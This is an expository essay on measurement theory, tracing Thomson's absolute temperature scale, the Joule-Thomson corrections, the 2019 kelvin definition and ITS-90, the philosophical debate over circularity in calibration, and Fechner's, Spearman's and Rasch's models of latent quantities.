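Neither scale depends on a substance, so that requirement gives no reason to prefer one. Joule and Thomson acknowledged this, writing that "any arbitrary function" of *Carnot's function* could define temperature. Carnot's function is the work an ideal engine produces from each unit of heat for each degree of temperature difference between the bodies, and it depends only on temperature. Mareš (2016), in *Do We Know What the Temperature Is?*, likewise says that Thomson chose a convenient form for Carnot's function instead of finding its form by experiment.

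One can describe both scales as making all degrees equal in work. Suppose a hundred ideal engines are arranged in a row, each spanning one degree between the steam point and the ice point. The engines do equal work on the first scale if each receives a fresh unit of heat, and on the second if each receives the heat that the previous one gave out. In the second arrangement, if 373 units enter the first engine, every engine turns one unit into work, and the last gives 273 units to the ice. The theory of engines doesn't make either arrangement more fundamental, but the midpoint between the ice and steam points is at about 46 °C on the first scale and 50 °C on the second.

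Thomson chose the second because it was close to existing practice. He and Joule had found that Carnot's function is almost exactly inversely proportional to temperature on the air thermometer, counted from that thermometer's own zero. Defining temperature as the inverse of Carnot's function would therefore hardly change most existing readings. This is a reason of convenience, like those Poincaré described for clocks.

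However, both definitions also depend on the factual claim that ideal engines give the same ratio Q₁/Q₂ whatever they contain. No convention could make this true, and the corresponding claim about expanding substances is false.

### Measuring how far air is from ideal

Nobody can build a perfectly reversible engine. Its moving parts would need to be frictionless, and heat would have to flow without a temperature difference to drive it, so a cycle would take forever.

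Theory provides a substitute, because a thermometer filled with an ideal gas would show temperatures on the second scale exactly. According to NYU, this holds if the gas turns all the heat it absorbs into work when it expands at a constant temperature. The German physician Julius Robert Mayer had assumed that gases behave this way, but in a real gas a little of the heat goes into separating molecules that attract one another. To correct an air thermometer, Joule and Thomson therefore had to find out how far air departs from Mayer's assumption.

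Joule had tried to detect the effect in 1844. He let air at 21 atmospheres rush from one vessel into an empty one, with both under water, and found no change in the water's temperature. He and Thomson later calculated that the air should have cooled by 2.8 °C, but that this would have cooled the water and metal around it by only 0.003 °C, which was too little for the experiment to detect.

In their new experiments they measured the temperature of the air directly. A pump drove air through a long copper coil in a water bath, which brought the air to the bath's temperature. The air then passed through a tight plug of cotton wool or silk, which slowed it and let its pressure fall steadily. An ideal gas would leave the plug at the same temperature as it entered.

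Changing the pressure disturbed the outgoing air's temperature for up to half an hour, so they ran the pump for at least an hour and a half before recording anything. These are their average results:

| Plug | Fall in pressure (pounds per square inch) | Cooling (°C) | Cooling per pound (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton wool, 191 grains | 6.3 | 0.108 | 0.0170 |
| Cotton wool, 382 grains | 21.4 | 0.354 | 0.0165 |
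| Silk, 580 grains | 39.9 | 0.707 | 0.0177 |
| Silk, 740 grains | 64.5 | 1.110 | 0.0172 |

The cooling was nearly proportional to the fall in pressure, at about a quarter of a degree per atmosphere. In Joule and Thomson's 1862 figures, carbon dioxide cooled almost five times as much as air.

### From the cooling to the corrections

To turn this cooling into a correction, Joule and Thomson needed a formula for air that contained the absolute temperature T. They used

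pv = AT + B + (C + D/T + G/T²) × d,

where p is the pressure, v is the volume of a pound of air, d is its density compared with ordinary air, and the other letters are constants. An ideal gas would have only the term AT. They found the constants from the cooling and from Regnault's measurements of how air expands and compresses.

The cooling experiments were essential because measurements of pressure and volume alone cannot determine T. Such measurements can only relate the pressure and volume of one gas to the readings of another thermometer. The cooling also depends on heat and work, the quantities used to define T.

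The way the cooling varied with pressure implied that B is zero. Unlike the terms in brackets, B does not disappear as the air gets thinner, so with a nonzero B, even extremely thin air would have given the wrong absolute temperature.

Joule and Thomson could then estimate the absolute temperature of melting ice. In a vessel of ordinary air, each degree of warming raises the pressure by 0.003665 of its value at the ice point. If air were an ideal gas, this would put melting ice at 1 / 0.003665, or 272.85 degrees. Regnault's measurements at other densities suggested that this fraction would be 0.00365343 for extremely thin air, which puts melting ice at 273.72 degrees.

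They also calculated what standard air thermometers would read at various absolute temperatures:

| Absolute degrees above melting ice | Air at constant volume | Air at constant pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20.030 | 20.040 |
| 40 | 40.040 | 40.048 |
| 60 | 60.037 | 60.047 |
| 80 | 80.022 | 80.028 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 199.820 | 199.798 |
| 300 | 299.592 | 299.562 |

The air thermometer was very nearly right by the standard of Kelvin's absolute scale, which nobody had when Regnault recommended the instrument. Its readings need corrections of less than a twentieth of a degree between the fixed points and about four-tenths of a degree at 300 degrees. Regnault's two mercury thermometers had disagreed by more than ten times as much at that temperature.

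### Temperatures inside the calculation

The calculation used readings from ordinary thermometers, including the kind it was meant to correct. Joule and Thomson measured the cooling in ordinary degrees. They also assumed that air expands uniformly between 0 and 100 degrees, because the air thermometer defined those degrees.

This caused little error because the correction was small. According to their table, 20 absolute degrees appear as 20.03 on the air thermometer, an error of 0.15 per cent. The whole correction for the behaviour of real air moved the ice point by only 0.87 degrees, and 0.15 per cent of that is about a thousandth of a degree. Even if the thermometers had been ten times less accurate, the result would have changed by only about a hundredth of a degree.

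In 1887 the British physicist Hugh Callendar and the French chemist Henri Le Chatelier used a simpler version of the method, which NYU sets out. They wrote the law for air as

pv = (1 − φ) RT, with φ = 0.001173 × (p/p₀) × (T₀/T)³,

where R is a constant, p₀ is the standard pressure and T₀ is the temperature of melting ice. To find T from p and v we need φ, but to find φ we need T. We can start by using the air thermometer's reading for T in the formula for φ. If that reading is wrong by half a degree near the ice point, φ will be wrong by about half a per cent of its value, and the resulting T by less than 0.002 degrees. We can then put the new T into the formula and repeat the calculation.

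Near the ice point, each round reduces the remaining error to about a third of a per cent of its previous size. At −150 °C, where φ is larger, each round leaves about 4 per cent. The method would fail if φ were so large that an error in T produced an equal or larger error in the next estimate. According to NYU, Joule and Thomson stopped after one correction. Strictly, someone must check that the corrections keep shrinking for each gas and that the corrected thermometers using different gases agree.

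Their larger errors came from poor data about air. A different formula, by the Scottish engineer William Rankine, gave 272.82 for the ice point instead of roughly 273.7. They preferred the higher value because Rankine's formula made Carnot's function vary with pressure, which it cannot do. They thought the higher value was uncertain by two or three tenths of a degree, but it was about half a degree above the modern value of 273.15.

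### The 2019 definition of the kelvin

A ratio of heats determines only the ratio of two temperatures, so someone must also choose the size of a degree. Joule and Thomson set the difference between the ice and steam points at 100 to match existing thermometers. They thought it would be better to assign a number to a single point, and that scientists would eventually have to do so.

Scientists later did this for the kelvin, the international unit of temperature, which is the same size as a Celsius degree. Until 2019, one kelvin was defined as 1/273.16 of the temperature of the *triple point* of water, at which ice, liquid water and vapour can exist together. The size of the unit therefore still depended on water, even though the scale itself did not depend on any substance.

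The International Bureau of Weights and Measures guide *Mise en pratique for the definition of the kelvin in the SI* (2019) gives the current definition, which fixes the Boltzmann constant k at exactly 1.380649 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. This constant converts temperature into energy. For example, the average energy of motion of an atom in a thin gas at temperature T is (3/2)kT. One kelvin is now the change in temperature that changes kT by 1.380649 × 10⁻²³ joules.

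The new definition keeps Thomson's 1854 choice of function, since it makes temperature proportional to energy rather than to the logarithm of energy. BIPM notes that scientists could in principle measure temperature in joules instead of kelvins, and that the kelvin remains for historical and practical reasons.

The 2019 redefinition of the kelvin moved an uncertainty from the Boltzmann constant, k, to the triple point of water. Before then, the triple point was exactly 273.16 K, and k had a measured value with a relative uncertainty of 3.7 × 10⁻⁷. Now k is exact, and the triple point has an uncertainty of 273.16 × 3.7 × 10⁻⁷, or about 0.0001 K. Laboratories can reproduce the triple point more precisely (to within 0.00005 K) than they know its value.

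### Thermometers that realise the definition

*Realising* a unit means finding the value and uncertainty of an actual quantity in a way consistent with the unit's definition. The definition of the kelvin does not prescribe any experiment for doing this.

The most direct way is to use a *primary thermometer*, which gives temperature from measurements of other quantities through a well-understood law. Physical theory thus supplies the function f that was missing from the four-step circle.

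| Thermometer | What it measures | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Acoustic | Speed of sound u in a gas | u² = γkT / m |
| Dielectric | How much a gas of pressure p changes an electrical capacitor | (ε − 1) / (ε + 2) = αp / (3ε₀kT) |
| Noise | Random voltage V across a resistor | Average V² = 4kTRΔf |

In the first law, m is the average mass of a molecule, and γ is the ratio of the gas's two heat capacities, which is 5/3 for a gas of single atoms such as argon. At the triple point of water, sound travels through low-pressure argon at about 307.8 metres per second. In the second, ε is the gas's relative dielectric constant, α measures how easily an electric field distorts its atoms, and ε₀ is a constant of nature. In the third, R is the resistance and Δf is the range of frequencies measured. Above about 1,235 K, laboratories can also calculate temperature from the brightness of a glowing cavity.

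The gas thermometers still need corrections like those of Joule and Thomson, because the laws in the table hold exactly only for an ideal gas. Experimenters measure at several pressures and extrapolate the result to zero pressure. An error in this step could affect every thermometer that uses the same gas.

To guard against shared errors of this kind, the committee that prepared the new definition required in 2014 that k be measured by at least two fundamentally different methods (Gaiser 2026, *The redefinition of the kelvin*). Acoustic measurements reached uncertainties below one part per million, while a dielectric measurement reached 1.9 parts per million and a noise measurement 2.7. The noise thermometer is especially useful as a check because it does not rely on the behaviour of a gas. But its uncertainty corresponds to about 0.0007 K at the triple point, so it could not reveal a smaller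 error in the acoustic results.

### The practical scale and its errors

Primary thermometers are slow and complicated, and few laboratories have them. Most precise thermometers are calibrated to the International Temperature Scale of 1990, or ITS-90. It assigns exact temperature values to reproducible states, such as the freezing of tin and silver, and specifies the instruments and equations for measuring temperatures between them. Over much of the range, the instrument is a platinum wire whose electrical resistance changes with temperature.

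ITS-90 temperature, written T₉₀, is only an approximation to the thermodynamic temperature T. The numbers assigned to the fixed points stay the same while the scale is in force, even if later research shows that they are wrong. These are some of the current estimates of the difference in BIPM's *Updated Estimates of the Differences between Thermodynamic Temperature T and the ITS-90*:

| State | T₉₀ (K) | T − T₉₀ (thousandths of a kelvin) | Standard uncertainty |
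|---|---|---|---|
| Argon, triple point | 83.8058 | −4.21 | 0.15 |
| Mercury, triple point | 234.3156 | −2.89 | 0.13 |
| Gallium, melting | 302.9146 | 3.84 | 0.34 |
| Water, boiling | 373.124 | 9.74 | 0.6 |
| Tin, freezing | 505.078 | 11.5 | 1.3 |
| Aluminium, freezing | 933.473 | 28.7 | 6.6 |
| Silver, freezing | 1,234.93 | 46.2 | 14 |
| Copper, freezing | 1,357.77 | 52.1 | 20 |

By these estimates, water boils at about 99.984 °C. The steam point used to be 100 degrees by definition, but people now measure it.

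The thermodynamic definition lets metrologists ask how far ITS-90 departs from thermodynamic temperature, T, and answer with a number and an uncertainty. Mach had ruled out a similar question, whether a standard is itself uniform. Metrologists keep using ITS-90 because it is easier to use and gives more repeatable results than measuring T directly, as stated in the official text reproduced by Omega. Anyone who needs T can measure T₉₀ and add the estimated difference, T − T₉₀.

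The evidence is best near room temperature and below. BIPM's *Highlights of the WG-CTh since 2024* describes a nearly complete comparison of three kinds of primary gas thermometer between 4 and 303 K. Above 335 K, the estimates in the table date from 2011, and some are based on very little data. The estimate at the freezing point of lead, about 601 K, comes from a single measurement with a gas thermometer, as Gaiser shows. At the freezing point of gold, about 1,337 K, one laboratory found T to be 0.056 K above T₉₀ and another found it 0.029 K below, though their uncertainties are large enough to explain much of the gap.

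The same BIPM working group has proposed conditions for replacing ITS-90. Two of them are new measurements above 400 K by at least two fundamentally different methods, and a study of whether the benefits would justify the cost. Some laboratories are already trying to bypass the practical scale. NPL, the British national measurement laboratory, is building an acoustic thermometer that can calibrate platinum thermometers directly between 100 and 300 K. The working group's last condition is therefore a survey of whether primary thermometry is still limited to a few laboratories. If it isn't, a new practical scale might not be needed.

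## Whether the circle is vicious: iteration, coherence and realism

By the best current estimates, water boils at 99.984 °C, but the thermometers behind that figure were developed from earlier instruments whose makers marked the boiling point as 100. Each generation of makers used older instruments to build new ones, then used the new ones to show that the older ones were wrong. Whether this history can justify the modern figure depends partly on what justification requires.

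Foundationalists hold that some beliefs justify themselves and that all others must rest on these. Thermometry meets this standard poorly, because nobody had a secure belief about the size of a temperature difference before thermometers existed. Coherentists hold that no belief justifies itself, and that a belief is supported by belonging to a system of beliefs that support one another. Tal describes recent philosophy of measurement as broadly coherentist. Chang is also a coherentist, but NYU quotes him as valuing coherentism mainly as an account of progress.

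### Respect and correction

Chang calls this kind of progress *epistemic iteration*, a process that creates "successive stages of knowledge, each building on the preceding one", to serve some aim of inquiry better. Following what Chang calls the principle of respect, inquirers start by accepting an existing system of knowledge, even if they suspect it has faults. They then correct it using what they learned by relying on it. *Sensory Measurements* (Barwich and Chang 2015) describes the path from mercury to gas thermometers and then to Kelvin's scale in this way.

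| New standard | What it kept | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Thermoscope | The order that touch gives in plain cases | Touch, where two hands disagree about one bowl |
| Mercury thermometer | The thermoscope's order | Nothing at first, but it added numbers |
| Air thermometer | The two fixed points | Mercury readings, by up to 10.5 degrees near 350 |
| Kelvin's second scale | A hundred degrees between the fixed points | Air readings, by about 0.4 degrees at 300 |

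Respect for an existing standard can be partial. Regnault trusted mercury thermometers for the cool tubes of his apparatus in the same experiments that led him to reject them for hot baths.

Putting numbers on a thermoscope adds to it without contradicting it. Chang calls this *enrichment*, and its result can look circular. In an example that NYU repeats, a town with a single bridge names the street over it Bridge Street. When the town later builds more bridges, the old one needs a name, and people call it Bridge Street Bridge. Each step was sensible, even though the resulting name sounds like nonsense.

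*Self-correction* is more puzzling, because it is unclear how an instrument can be used to find its own faults. Chang compares it to looking in a mirror through scratched glasses. The wearer needs the glasses to see anything as fine as a scratch, but can still see the scratches in the mirror because they spoil only part of the view. The faults of mercury thermometers were also uneven, varying with the kind of glass and growing with temperature, so Regnault could expose them by comparing the thermometers with each other.

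### Correcting the same measurement repeatedly

Repeating a measurement sometimes removes an error that can't be removed in one step. The instrument maker Daniel Gabriel Fahrenheit tried to measure the temperature of a mixture of two liquids, but the mixing vessel warmed or cooled the mixture. To avoid this, he had to start with the vessel at the mixture's temperature, which was what he was trying to measure. Chang's solution, as NYU presents it, is to start with the vessel halfway between the temperatures of the two liquids, measure the mixture, set the vessel to that reading, and repeat.

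Suppose the liquids alone would settle at 40 degrees, the halfway temperature is 50, and the vessel needs a tenth as much heat per degree as the liquids. A vessel that starts at v degrees then gives a reading of

(40 + 0.1v) / 1.1.

If the experimenter starts from v = 50, the successive readings are 40.91, 40.08 and 40.01. Each round divides the error by 11, and the experimenter does not need to know the right answer or anything about the vessel.

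But this procedure removes only the error caused by the vessel. If the mixture also loses one degree to the room before each reading, the readings converge equally well, but to 38.9. Someone who checked only how well successive readings agreed could not tell the two cases apart.

NYU compares epistemic iteration with Newton's method for solving an equation f(x) = 0, which turns each guess into a better one by the rule

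xₙ₊₁ = xₙ − f(xₙ) / f′(xₙ).

In Newton's method for solving x² − 2 = 0, a first guess of 1 leads to 1.5, 1.4167 and then 1.4142. A first guess of −1 leads to −1.4142, so the first guess can determine the answer, and for some equations the guesses never converge. A mathematician can check the result by squaring it, but nobody can compare a measured temperature with the true one, so thermometry needs other evidence that repeated corrections have converged on the right value.

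### From above and from within

Van Fraassen says we can judge such a history *from above*, using today's theory to explain what earlier experimenters were doing, or *from within*, asking what they had reason to believe at the time.

In his experiment with mixtures, for example, De Luc assumed that water has a constant specific heat. Seen from above, with the help of later theory, this was nearly right, but from within De Luc's own situation it was untested. Mercury thermometers agreed with the temperatures he calculated from this assumption better than thermometers filled with any other liquid he tried. That gave him good reason to prefer mercury, but he couldn't be sure of it without testing the assumption.

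The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, from either point of view, coordination succeeds by making theory and instruments more coherent. But neither view is enough to justify a measurement. The view from above assumes modern theory, which depends on measurements developed from the ones it is supposed to explain. The view from within can show that each step was reasonable, but such steps can still lead to errors like Wedgwood's furnace temperatures.

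Van Fraassen thinks the circle looks vicious only to someone who wants a starting point without presuppositions. This would require separate access to nature, theory and measurement, which he calls an "impossible god-like view" (quoted in Isaac 2019, *Epistemic loops and measurement realism*). A conference paper, *measurement hermeneutics and standardization* (2022), goes further, describing the circle as always present in measurement and standardization as only temporary. The kelvin's history partly supports this, since scientists changed its definition as recently as 2019. But that change left the triple point of water uncertain by only about 0.0001 K, so a permanent circle need not do much harm.

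### Inferring an outcome through a model

Iteration describes how measurement improves over decades. Tal and others have also studied what happens within a single measurement. On their *model-based account*, an object, an instrument and their surroundings interact in a physical process, and people use a simplified model of that process to infer the outcome from the instrument's reading. The same reading can therefore lead to different outcomes if the models differ.

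For example, suppose a thermometer with only its bulb in boiling water reads 210.4 °F. The outcome is 210.4 °F if we assume that all the mercury is at the water's temperature, but 212 °F if we allow for the cooler mercury in the stem, as the Royal Society's committee did.

*Calibration* is the work of building and testing such a model. It produces what Tal calls a calibration function, which relates the quantity, the reading and any outside influences. For the committee's thermometer it would be roughly

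reading = T − s(T − Tₛ) / 11,500,

where T is the temperature of the water, Tₛ is the temperature of the stem, and s is the length of exposed mercury, measured in degrees. If the committee's 180 degrees of exposed mercury make the reading 1.6 degrees too low, 90 degrees should make it only 0.8 too low, and with none exposed the error should disappear. Anyone can test these predictions by lowering the thermometer further into the pot, without knowing the true temperature.

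One can also calibrate an instrument as a "black box" by recording its readings beside those of a standard without explaining them. This is often good enough, but it gives little guidance about how the instrument will behave in new conditions.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, advocates of the model-based account judge a model by two kinds of coherence. The model's assumptions should fit our other beliefs about the quantity, because that fit is evidence that we are measuring the quantity we intended. Its outcomes should also agree across different instruments, environments and models, because that agreement is evidence that they describe the object and not a quirk of the apparatus.

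### Ohm's two sets of experiments

Iteration was much faster in Ohm's work on electric circuits than in thermometry. Luchetti divides Ohm's work into two phases, which began less than a year apart.

In 1825 Ohm used a battery to send a current through wires of different lengths. He compared each wire with a very short standard wire and measured the "loss of force", the fraction by which the current's magnetic effect fell when the longer wire replaced the standard. He summarised the results in the formula

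v = m log(1 + x/a),

in which x stands for the wire's length, v for the loss of force, and m and a for constants.

Ohm's readings also showed that something was wrong with the battery. The force with the standard wire should have stayed the same, but it fell during each series of measurements, and the current surged whenever he opened the circuit to change wires. At first he took the standard reading before and after each test and averaged the results. By July he was inserting each new wire before removing the old one and running separate experiments on how quickly the battery weakened.

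That winter Ohm followed a journal editor's advice and replaced the battery with a *thermocouple*. This consisted of copper and bismuth joined at two points, one in boiling water and the other in melting ice, and the temperature difference between them drove the current. The surges disappeared. Ohm no longer needed the standard wire, so he could record the force for each wire directly. His new formula was

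X = a / (b + x),

where X is the magnetic effect, a is the "exciting force" of the source, and b is the resistance of the rest of the circuit. This is an early form of Ohm's law.

The new formula helps explain why the old one had seemed to work. If the standard wire is short enough to ignore, the new formula implies a loss of force of x / (b + x). If we choose the old formula's constants so that the two agree for short wires, the old formula becomes v = ½ ln(1 + 2x/b).

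| Length of wire (b = 1) | Loss by the new formula | Loss by the old formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.52 |

For the longest wire, the old formula gives a loss greater than the whole force, which is impossible. Luchetti notes that Ohm recognised that the formula failed for very long wires.

Ohm kept his torsion balance and the laws that justified using it, but changed the source of current, the calibration and the quantity he was measuring. Luchetti concludes that Ohm relied on a different measurement coordination in each phase. The new coordination depended partly on thermometry, because Ohm trusted the thermocouple to be steady partly because boiling water and melting ice have steady temperatures. It also depended on a still disputed theory of how heat produces electricity.

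Ohm tested the new formula by putting one junction in ice and leaving the other at room temperature, about 9 °C. This should have changed a but not b, and he believed it did. The test could have contradicted the formula, but he reported only one such temperature difference. He also used the same kind of balance in both phases, so they were not independent in that respect.

### Agreement about the wrong thing

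Coherence might also bring instruments into agreement about something that is not a real quantity, or not the one their users have in mind. A thermometer wrapped in damp cloth reads too low because evaporation cools it, and the error is greater in dry air. If people had only ever used thermometers like this, all of them would read about 18 in a room at 30 °C with 30 per cent relative humidity, and about 27 in a room at the same temperature with 80 per cent. The thermometers would agree within each room, whatever their glass or liquid, and so pass Regnault's test of comparability, even though the "temperature" they measured would depend on humidity as well as heat.

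The users could discover this by leaving a sealed bottle of water in each room and then putting the bottles in contact. No heat would pass between them, even though the thermometer readings in the two rooms had differed by nine degrees. Comparing more damp thermometers would not have revealed the problem.

Barwich and Chang accept that agreement gives only provisional support. They describe a process of *mutual grounding*, in which scientists try several plausible standards, find a group that agree fairly well, and use that group for further work. This is how other pyrometers displaced Wedgwood's. Their claim that there was no absolute right or wrong in the process seems too weak for Wedgwood's case, since his pyrometer even put the melting points of metals in the wrong order.

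Universal time raises a similar worry. Isaac explains that its official value is a weighted average of many atomic clocks, with the most weight given to those that have stayed closest to past averages. Tal concludes that the stability of this average is primarily knowledge about how instruments behave, and that we cannot divide it into human and natural contributions. Isaac replies that no choice of weights could make erratic clocks agree to many decimal places. The official average also remains tied to caesium atoms, whose vibrations define the second.

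Agreement between instruments is less informative when people have adjusted them to match each other. Watkins (2024), in *Paleoclimate Proxies and the Benefits of Disunity*, discusses tree rings, ice cores and other natural traces of past climates, which scientists usually calibrate against thermometer records but not against each other. Watkins argues that this keeps the traces more independent, so their agreement is more surprising. They are not fully independent, because their calibrations all rely on thermometers. If scientists calibrate tree rings and ice cores on twentieth-century temperatures, the two should agree about the twentieth century whether or not the method is sound, so the real evidence for the method is their agreement about earlier centuries.

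### Realism and its rivals

Realists think that agreement between very different methods is best explained by a real quantity that all of them detect. Isaac gives the example of Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a mole of a substance. Jean Perrin estimated it from Brownian motion, the jiggling of tiny grains in a liquid. Robert Millikan measured the charge of one electron and divided it into the charge of a mole of electrons, which with modern values gives

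96,485 / (1.602 × 10⁻¹⁹) ≈ 6.02 × 10²³.

Perrin used Brownian motion as evidence, while Millikan treated it only as a source of noise. Other physicists obtained similar values from the glow of hot bodies and the blue of the sky. Early methods often agreed only on the order of magnitude. By 1911 Millikan had a value to four significant figures, and by 2014 physicists had one to at least nine.

Isaac accepts that measurement develops through iteration but argues that this is compatible with realism. When a new fossil blurs the line between birds and dinosaurs, biologists can redraw it, but scientists cannot redefine a three-degree gap between two thermometers, because the distance between the numbers existed before anyone used them for temperatures. If the gap shrinks as methods improve, nature must be stable enough to allow it. Isaac therefore defends *fixed point realism*, the view that successful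 measurement reveals stable points in the world and the pattern of distances between them, even if our theories about those points are wrong.

This argument is convincing about the points but less so about the distances. Isaac's examples of stable points include absolute zero, which is about 273 degrees below melting ice on Thomson's 1854 scale but infinitely far below it on his 1848 scale. Instruments that agree on one scale also agree on the other, so we need either a theory or a convention to say which distances are real. Fixed point realism was supposed to need no particular theory. Avogadro's number avoids this problem because it is a count of particles.

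Van Fraassen draws an empiricist conclusion from the same history. On his view, one can accept a theory because it fits everything we observe, without believing its claims about things we cannot observe. The agreement between methods is then a fact that a good theory must fit, and it needs no further explanation.

Chang, a pragmatist, calls for judging progress by virtues such as precision, consistency and scope. In a passage that NYU quotes, he argues that progress "cannot mean closer approach to the truth" if we want to assess it. He later wrote that truth in such cases rests mainly on coherence with the rest of the system. El Mawas (2021) replies that a philosophy based on scientific practice can include both coherence and correspondence to reality, and that the two may be complementary.

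Realists also make the weaker argument that measurement error makes no sense without true values. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, one can instead define accuracy by how closely the values that the evidence allows agree with each other. There may also be no exact true value. "The speed of sound in air", for instance, assumes that the air has a uniform composition, temperature and pressure, which real air never quite has.

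We can have evidence about whether an estimate is close to the true value even though, as Chang rightly says, nobody can compare the two directly. Agreement between independent methods can provide such evidence, just as a detective who did not see a crime has good reason to believe several witnesses who never met but give the same account.

### Signs of productive iteration

Whichever of these views is right, some observable signs help to separate iteration that discovers something from iteration that only brings instruments into line.

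One condition is agreement between independent methods. Thermometry met this condition late, because Regnault mostly compared gases with other gases. Modern measurements of the Boltzmann constant using sound, capacitors and electrical noise meet it much better, though independent evidence is still limited above 400 K. Tal doubts that measurement of well-being by questionnaire can develop in the same way as measurement of physical quantities.

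Unexplained error should also shrink. A smaller total spread is not enough, because people can get one by discarding the instruments that disagree. In the 1770s, the best makers' boiling points differed by two or three degrees Fahrenheit, until the Royal Society's committee explained most of the gap. A century later, the unexplained differences between good gas thermometers were hundredths of a degree. Thermometry has met this condition well, but thermometers that agree closely can still share an error, as with Fahrenheit's vessel.

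Successful new predictions are stronger evidence, especially when they concern things that played no part in setting up the scale. Dalton's scale failed this test because his laws for liquids turned out to be false. Thomson's scale did much better. He defined temperature through heat engines, but the same T appears in the law for the random voltage across a resistor. A laboratory can therefore measure the speed of sound in argon, use it to calculate the Boltzmann constant, and predict the size of that voltage.

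Finally, it should be possible for a correction to fail. De Luc's defenders could have defended the mercury thermometer by changing what they assumed about the specific heat of water, and his experiment could not have shown that they were wrong. Joule and Thomson's correction to the air thermometer was easier to test, because the same method had to work for other gases too. If different gas thermometers had still disagreed after correction, something in the theory or the experiments would have been wrong. Joule and Thomson did not fully carry out this test themselves, but modern comparisons of gas thermometers do so much more strictly.

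Scientists sometimes correct their measurements to fit a theory. In an example from the historian Thomas Kuhn, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dalton's law that elements combine in whole-number proportions at first conflicted with some of the best measurements. Chemists improved their techniques by assuming the law was true. If they kept only the techniques that gave whole numbers, the later agreement was weak evidence for the law. The evidence would be much stronger if the same techniques also gave whole numbers for compounds the chemists had not used in choosing those techniques.

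## Latent-variable models and the scale they leave open

While Joule and Thomson were working out their corrections to the air thermometer, the German physicist Gustav Fechner was trying to measure sensation. He published his main work on it in 1860 and coined the word *psychophysics* for the study of how mind and body are related. Fechner could measure a weight in grams, but not how heavy it felt. Like the early thermometer makers, he faced a circularity: he needed a measurement law to infer the feeling from the weight, but he could not test that law without already having a measure of the feeling.

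### Fechner's scale of sensation

Fechner drew on the physiologist Ernst Heinrich Weber's experiments on the smallest differences people notice. Luchetti gives Weber's result as ΔR/R = c, where R is the strength of a stimulus, ΔR is the smallest noticeable increase, and c is a constant for each sense. If c is 1/30 for lifted weights, people can barely tell 310 grams from 300, and 620 from 600.

Fechner then treated every just-noticeable increase as an equal increase in sensation. Each step multiplies the weight by 31/30, so it takes about 21 steps to get from 300 grams to 600, and another 21 to reach 1,200. The two doublings therefore add the same amount of sensation, and in general

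S = k ln(R/R₀),

where S is the sensation, R₀ is the weakest stimulus that people can feel, and k sets the unit.

Other rules fit Weber's experiments equally well. Suppose each noticeable increase makes the sensation 2 per cent stronger instead of adding a fixed amount. A sensation of 10 at 300 grams then becomes about 15.2 at 600 and 23.1 at 1,200, so the second doubling of the weight adds more than the first. People would notice the same differences in either case, just as a gas has the same pressures whether we number its states by Dalton's rule or the ordinary one.

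Luchetti argues that Fechner's response to the circularity relied on an idealising assumption that all people share the same physiology. This assumption is a reason to expect one law to hold for everyone, but it does not favour the logarithm over its rivals. In the 1950s Stevens asked people to put numbers on their sensations directly, which makes the person the measuring instrument. But using those numbers as measurements requires knowing how they depend on what people feel, which is the original problem.

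Fechner had a stimulus that anyone could weigh. Luchetti points out that much of psychology has no such external standard, because only the person who feels a state such as anxiety has access to it.

### One factor behind several tests

Psychologists therefore usually ask many questions and look for an attribute that would explain the pattern of answers. The English psychologist Charles Spearman introduced the simplest version of this method in 1904. In the *one-factor model*, a person's score on test j is

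xⱼ = λⱼF + eⱼ,

where F is the person's level of an unobserved factor, λⱼ (the *loading*) is how strongly the test depends on that factor, and eⱼ is everything else that affects the score. We can give the scores and the factor an average of 0 and a variance of 1. If the e terms are unrelated to F and to each other, the correlation between tests j and k should then equal λⱼλₖ.

Researchers estimate the loadings from the correlations between tests. For example, suppose vocabulary correlates 0.56 with reading and 0.48 with arithmetic, and reading correlates 0.42 with arithmetic. The square of the vocabulary loading is 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, so the loading is 0.8. The same method gives loadings of 0.7 for reading and 0.6 for arithmetic.

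This does not test the model, because three loadings can match three such correlations exactly, just as a straight line can pass through any two points. Adding a fourth test makes a check possible. If a memory test correlates 0.40 with vocabulary, its loading must be 0.5, and it should correlate 0.35 with reading and 0.30 with arithmetic. Observed values of 0.34 and 0.31 would support the model. A correlation of 0.55 with arithmetic would count against it, and might mean that the memory and arithmetic tests also both depend on working quickly.

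Even a good fit doesn't determine the unit of F, since we chose to set its variance to 1, or establish what F is, which is a question of construct validity. The formula also assumes that scores rise in a straight line with F. This cannot hold for a single question marked right or wrong, because a straight line eventually predicts probabilities above 1.

### The Rasch model

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a model for such questions in 1960. The probability that a person answers a question correctly is

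P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))),

where θ is the person's ability and b is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the probability is 0.50. It is 0.73 for someone whose ability is one unit above the difficulty and 0.88 for someone two units above. The formula is simpler in terms of *odds*, the probability of a right answer divided by the probability of a wrong one. The logarithm of the odds, or *log-odds*, is just θ − b.

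The data are a table of right and wrong answers, and the model's users estimate a number for each person and each question. Surprisingly, they can compare the difficulty of two questions without knowing anyone's ability. Consider a person who gets exactly one of the two right. The odds that it was the first are

exp(θ − b₁) / exp(θ − b₂) = exp(b₂ − b₁),

and θ has dropped out. If 200 people get exactly one of the questions right, and for 146 of them it is the first, the second question is harder by about ln(146/54), or 0.99 units.

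We can use the same calculation to check whether the model fits. We divide the 200 people into those with high and low scores on the rest of the test and estimate the difference in difficulty separately for each group. If the estimate is about 2 for the low scorers but 0.2 for the high scorers, the Rasch model is wrong for these questions. A more flexible model allows some questions to separate strong from weak candidates more sharply than others. Researchers now fit both kinds of model to AI benchmarks.

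A model's good fit to data is evidence for the model only if it could have failed to fit. In the 1920s the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone introduced models in which each stimulus produces a randomly varying image in the mind, and a person's response depends on the images. *Fechnerian Scaling* (2021) includes a proof that an unrestricted model of this type can reproduce any set of probabilities with which people judge pairs of stimuli to be the same or different. Such a model would fit perfectly even if it were wrong about how people make these judgments.

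### The same predictions on another scale

The Rasch model is much more restrictive, but its fit does not settle the scale of ability either. Suppose we replace each ability by its exponential, A = exp(θ), and each difficulty by D = exp(b). The formula becomes

P = A / (A + D).

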